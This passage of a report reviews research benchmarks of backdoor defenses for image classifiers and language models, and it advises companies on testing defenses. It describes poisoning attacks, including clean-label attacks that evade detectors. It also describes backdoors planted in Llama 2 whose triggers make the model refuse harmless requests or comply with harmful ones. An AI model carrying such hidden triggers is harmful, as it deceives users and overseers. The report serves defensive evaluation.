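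Abad and colleagues are also inconsistent about adaptive attackers. They write in their introduction that researchers almost never test defenses against such attackers, but 58% of the papers they surveyed considered one (about 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). The 58% figure is more reliable because they recorded this item for each paper, but it doesn't measure how hard anyone tried to break the defense. The team that built a defense usually designs the adaptive attack too, and has little reason to spend months on it.

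Other gaps matter more to someone who has to run a defense. Only about 5% of the papers reported run time. About 48% of the papers at AI conferences and 39% at security conferences reported clean accuracy, though some of the rest describe detectors, which need other measures. Most papers didn't discuss how the defense affects a model with no backdoor.

### The same attacks for every defense

For their own experiments, Abad and colleagues used MNIST, CIFAR-100 (small color pictures in 100 classes) and ImageNet-1K. They trained three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121) and one vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The five attacks were:

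- BadNets, which adds a small patch
- Blended, which overlays a faint picture
- WaNet, which bends the whole picture slightly
- AdvDoor, which adds a computed noise pattern
- Narcissus, a clean-label attack

Abad and colleagues tested each defense at poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, and also on clean data. They used fewer rates for Narcissus because a clean-label attacker can poison only pictures that already belong to the target class. They ran every defense with the default settings in its published code, which they consider the only fair and realistic choice because most of the original papers don't explain how to choose settings for an unknown attack.

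The table gives averages over attacks and networks at a poisoning rate of 1%. The row without a defense gives averages over all the poisoning rates, so comparisons with it are rough.

| Defense | CIFAR-100: ASR | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | ImageNet: ASR | ImageNet: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 75% | 74% | 71% |
| Spectral signatures | 63.5% | 57.9% | 84.6% | 16.0% |
| Neural attention distillation | 33.2% | 64.5% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
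| I-BAU | 24.6% | 40.2% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 22.7% | 12.3% | 0.2% | 70.8% |
| Trap and Replace | 18.1% | 55.2% | 2.9% | 14.6% |
| Proactive defensive backdoor | 36.7% | 64.8% | Did not finish | Did not finish |

Trap and Replace confines the backdoor to one part of the network and then replaces that part. The proactive defensive backdoor is a second backdoor that the defender plants during training to override the attacker's.

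On ImageNet, only Meta-Sift kept the attack success rate near zero with usable accuracy. Attention distillation reduced accuracy to 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes, although its developers had seen no obvious loss of accuracy in their own tests.

By contrast, Meta-Sift's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only 12.6% even with no attack, compared with about 80% for undefended models. This is odd because a method that keeps only the most trustworthy data should have more trouble with 1,000 classes than with 100. A company couldn't predict from these two results how well the method would work on a 300-class problem.

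The averages hide large differences between attacks. On CIFAR-100, attention distillation and the proactive backdoor lowered the ASR of some simpler triggers to 1% or less while keeping accuracy between 60% and 70%. Narcissus was harder to stop, and the most usable result against it was an ASR of about 22% with 53% accuracy, from Trap and Replace. A defense that works against difficult attacks can still fail against easy ones. Incompatibility clustering, a data filter from 2023, left BadNets with an ASR of 93.8%, although BadNets is the oldest and simplest of the five attacks.

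### When poisoned pictures outnumber clean ones

Spectral signatures probably did poorly partly because CIFAR-100 has so many classes. Its 50,000 training images come to only 500 per class. A poisoning rate of 1% means 500 poisoned images, and if they all carry the same wrong label, as in most of these attacks, they make up about half of the target class. At 20% there are 10,000 of them, and the clean images are the outliers. This explanation fits the rise in attack success rate after filtering, from 41% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% to 95% at 20%.

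The original rule for how many pictures to remove also fails here, because with 500 poisoned pictures it would require removing 750 from every class, more than a clean class contains.

These poisoning rates also make the attacks less realistic. Poisoning 1% of ImageNet would add more than 10,000 pictures to a class of about 1,000, which a developer could notice by counting the labels. The study therefore gives good evidence that default settings don't transfer between datasets, but weaker evidence about how well spectral signatures would work against a careful attacker who poisons 50 pictures.

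Results also varied between identical runs. Abad and colleagues tested defenses against BadNets on CIFAR-100 ten times at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Clean accuracy was stable for most defenses, but the attack success rate fluctuated widely for more than half of them. A paper that reports a single run may therefore make a defense look more effective than it usually is.

### Detectors that missed the clean-label attack

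Abad and colleagues tested three programs that try to tell whether a finished model has a backdoor: Neural Cleanse; Unicorn, which extends trigger inversion to other kinds of trigger; and BAN, which looks for backdoors by adding noise to the network's neurons.

The researchers ran the detectors on ten models they had poisoned. The detectors caught successful BadNets and AdvDoor attacks on several kinds of network but missed successful Narcissus attacks. They did slightly better on ResNet-18, the kind of network researchers use most often when developing defenses, than on other networks. Ten models are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely, and a test without clean models can't measure false alarms.

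An attacker who keeps the labels correct therefore evades both the person checking the labels and, at least in these tests, the program checking the finished model.

### Time, memory and lost accuracy

Leaving out Unicorn, Neural Cleanse and runs that timed out, the 2,798 successful experiments took more than 170 days of computing, an average of about an hour and a half each. Including failed runs and preparation, the study used up a year's allocation for two accounts on Snellius, the Dutch national supercomputer.

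Several defenses could not handle the larger dataset. Incompatibility clustering, the proactive backdoor and AIBD (a 2025 defense based on adversarial examples) did not finish within ten hours, and some ImageNet runs failed because they needed over 300 GB of memory. Some defenses also took longer on clean models than on backdoored ones, perhaps because they kept searching for a backdoor that wasn't there. A company that scans every model it downloads will mostly scan clean ones, so it should plan for the longer running time.

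Defenses can also reduce the accuracy of models that were never attacked. On CIFAR-100, attention distillation left such models with an average accuracy of 68%, about 12 percentage points below undefended models, and I-BAU left them at 40%. If only one dataset in 100 is poisoned, a company that routinely applies such a repair loses accuracy on 99 clean models for each poisoned one it might fix. It makes sense to use a defense routinely if it leaves clean models almost unchanged, but a repair that does this much damage is better kept for models the company has good reason to suspect.

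### BackdoorBench and the effect of poisoning rates

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an older benchmark, supports some of these findings under more favorable conditions. It tested 12 attacks against 16 defenses on four image datasets, for 11,492 combinations of attack, defense and setting. With 5% poisoning and one ResNet, most defenses lowered the attack success rate without a large loss of accuracy. The defenses performed much worse on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and Wu and colleagues concluded that researchers need to test defenses on larger datasets.

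They combined both effects in one score, the defense effectiveness rate:

DER = (max(0, drop in ASR) − max(0, drop in clean accuracy) + 1) / 2

A defense that does nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores close to 1. Based on the figures in the table above, Meta-Sift's score is about (0.738 − 0.002 + 1) / 2 = 0.87 on ImageNet, but (0.513 − 0.627 + 1) / 2 = 0.44 on CIFAR-100, which is worse than using no defense. The score weights a percentage point of ASR and a point of accuracy equally, although accuracy probably matters more for a photo-sorting service and stopping the backdoor probably matters more for a border-control system.

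Wu and colleagues also found that a higher poisoning rate can make a backdoor easier to remove. Filters such as activation clustering usually let more of the attack through at higher rates, but fine-tuning methods often failed at medium rates and worked at high ones. In one clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 with a 5% poisoning rate, the backdoored model scored 99% on the clean fine-tuning pictures, so fine-tuning had almost no errors to correct and hardly changed its weights. At 10%, the model scored 92%, and fine-tuning changed it much more. Attention distillation shows a similar pattern in the newer study, with an average ASR of 33% at a poisoning rate of 1% and 21% at 5%.

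Results for anti-backdoor learning, which sets aside the examples a network learns fastest, changed even more abruptly with the poisoning rate. None of the 500 pictures it set aside was poisoned at a 5% rate, but all of them were at 10%. A developer who tested it only at 10% would have concluded that it worked perfectly, but a real attacker would prefer the lower rate because fewer poisoned pictures are harder to notice.

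### Language models in BackdoorLLM

Neither image study shows how defenses perform on models that write text. In *BackdoorLLM*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran over 200 experiments attacking language models and tested seven defenses on one of the models, Llama 2 7B Chat. They planted backdoors with five kinds of trigger, including a rare word, the phrase "Current year: 2024", and three separate phrases at once. Some backdoors made the model refuse harmless requests with a fixed sentence, and the others were jailbreaks that made it comply with harmful ones.

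| Defense | Average ASR, refusals | Average ASR, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 84% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 clean examples | 38% | 84% |
| Rounding the weights to four bits | 82% | 83% |
| Pruning half of the weights | 27% | 86% |
| Changing how randomly the model picks words | 18% | 84% |
| CROW, which makes the model's layers behave more consistently | 5% | 86% |
| CleanGen, which replaces suspicious tokens as the model writes | 0.1% | 42% |

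The seventh defense, asking GPT-4 to identify prompts with a trigger, also did poorly on the refusal task.

Li and colleagues' table of defenses gives a 96% attack success rate for jailbreaks with no defense, which would make every method look somewhat useful. That appears to be a copying error, because the same five numbers appear in another table as results for misclassifying film reviews. The jailbreak results in that other table average 84%, and against that baseline only CleanGen made a real difference. The lower baseline also explains why they write that fine-tuning and CROW sometimes raised the attack success rate, which wouldn't be true against 96%.

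CleanGen's 42% is a better result than it appears, because the backdoored models complied with about a third of harmful requests even without a trigger. CleanGen therefore removed most of the extra compliance that the trigger caused.

Li and colleagues think the refusal backdoors were easier to stop because their output was always the same. A jailbreak can produce many different harmful answers, so a defense has no fixed pattern to suppress. They warn that good results on refusals "may give a false sense of security". The warning also applies to Microsoft's scanner, whose main test used a fixed output.

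Li and colleagues fine-tuned on only 100 ordinary instructions, with no examples of refusing harmful requests, so their result doesn't contradict the tests in which safety fine-tuning removed backdoors from Gemma and Qwen models. They tested the defenses mostly in single exchanges and only against backdoors planted through poisoned data, so the results don't cover long conversations or backdoors edited directly into the weights.

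There seems to be no 2026 rerun of the defense tests in either benchmark. *Backdoor4Good* (2026), a new benchmark for language models, covers beneficial uses of backdoors. A competition at IEEE SaTML, a machine-learning security conference, is more relevant. Entrants had until January 31, 2026 to submit lightweight methods for restoring backdoored language models without making them worse at ordinary tasks, according to the conference's *Call for Participation*. Such a contest can give a fairer comparison than papers by competing teams, because the organizers choose the models and all entrants work on the same ones.

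### Research on finished models, guidance on data

Nearly 60% of the defenses that Abad and colleagues surveyed work on finished models, and 33% work during training. Fewer than 5% work on data before training or combine stages. Much of the guidance concentrates on data before training, so an organization that follows it starts at the stage for which researchers have published the fewest tested methods.

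The gap comes partly from how defenses are classified. Abad and colleagues classify spectral signatures as a defense used during training because the method needs a trained network, although its purpose is to clean data. Wu and colleagues discuss activation clustering as a pre-training defense but mark it as post-training in their list of methods. The survey also covers only papers on backdoor defenses, so it probably leaves out most research on signatures and provenance records. But even if every defense used during training counted as work on data, more than half of the research would still be on finished models.

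Abad and colleagues want more work on the earlier stages, since a defense for a finished model assumes that the attack has already succeeded. They also acknowledge that people who download a model can't use defenses that need its training data. Research on defenses for finished models is more helpful to those people than the guidance is.

The guidance makes little use of comparative tests. MITRE's two main backdoor entries cite no research, and the agencies' joint sheet gives no test results, although both benchmarks were available before it came out. OWASP's AI Exchange reports some results, such as the MNIST figures for selective amnesia. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research program on backdoors, comes closest to official use of such tests. It describes BackdoorLLM and some of its findings, but it is a research report, not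 guidance for organizations.

### What a company can learn before choosing

A company can't use the large study by Abad and colleagues to decide which defense to buy. It covers only images and tests only a few of the 183 defenses surveyed (16 according to the abstract, 15 according to later passages). They admit that some of these would probably have done better with tuning. BackdoorBench also found that many defenses, especially pruning methods, depend heavily on one or two settings. Abad and colleagues tested every defense against the same five published attacks, so none faced an attacker who adapted to it.

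Laboratory experiments are more useful for ruling out claims about a defense than for confirming them. A success rate on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, isn't enough to show that a defense will work on a 1,000-class model, and a result for backdoors that produce a fixed output isn't enough to show that it will work on backdoors that enable jailbreaks. A company buying a defense should ask for results on a model like its own, with a similar number of poisoned examples, and for the accuracy and run time when no backdoor is present.

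If a supplier can't provide these, the company can run its own test. It can make 15 backdoored copies of its model, using three triggers and five random seeds for each, then apply the defense to those and to five clean copies. Applying the defense to all 20 would take 30 hours at the large study's average of an hour and a half per run. If the backdoors survive, the defense doesn't suit the company's model; otherwise, the test shows that it works against those three triggers at the settings tested.

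For an AI agent, the company also has to test the whole system. Matsuoka points out that testing a model in a chat window can't certify its behavior inside a different agent system, because a trigger may be the name of a connected tool, a set of permissions or something that builds up over several messages. The test copies should therefore have the same tools, memory and permissions as the real agent, but use dummy accounts and files.
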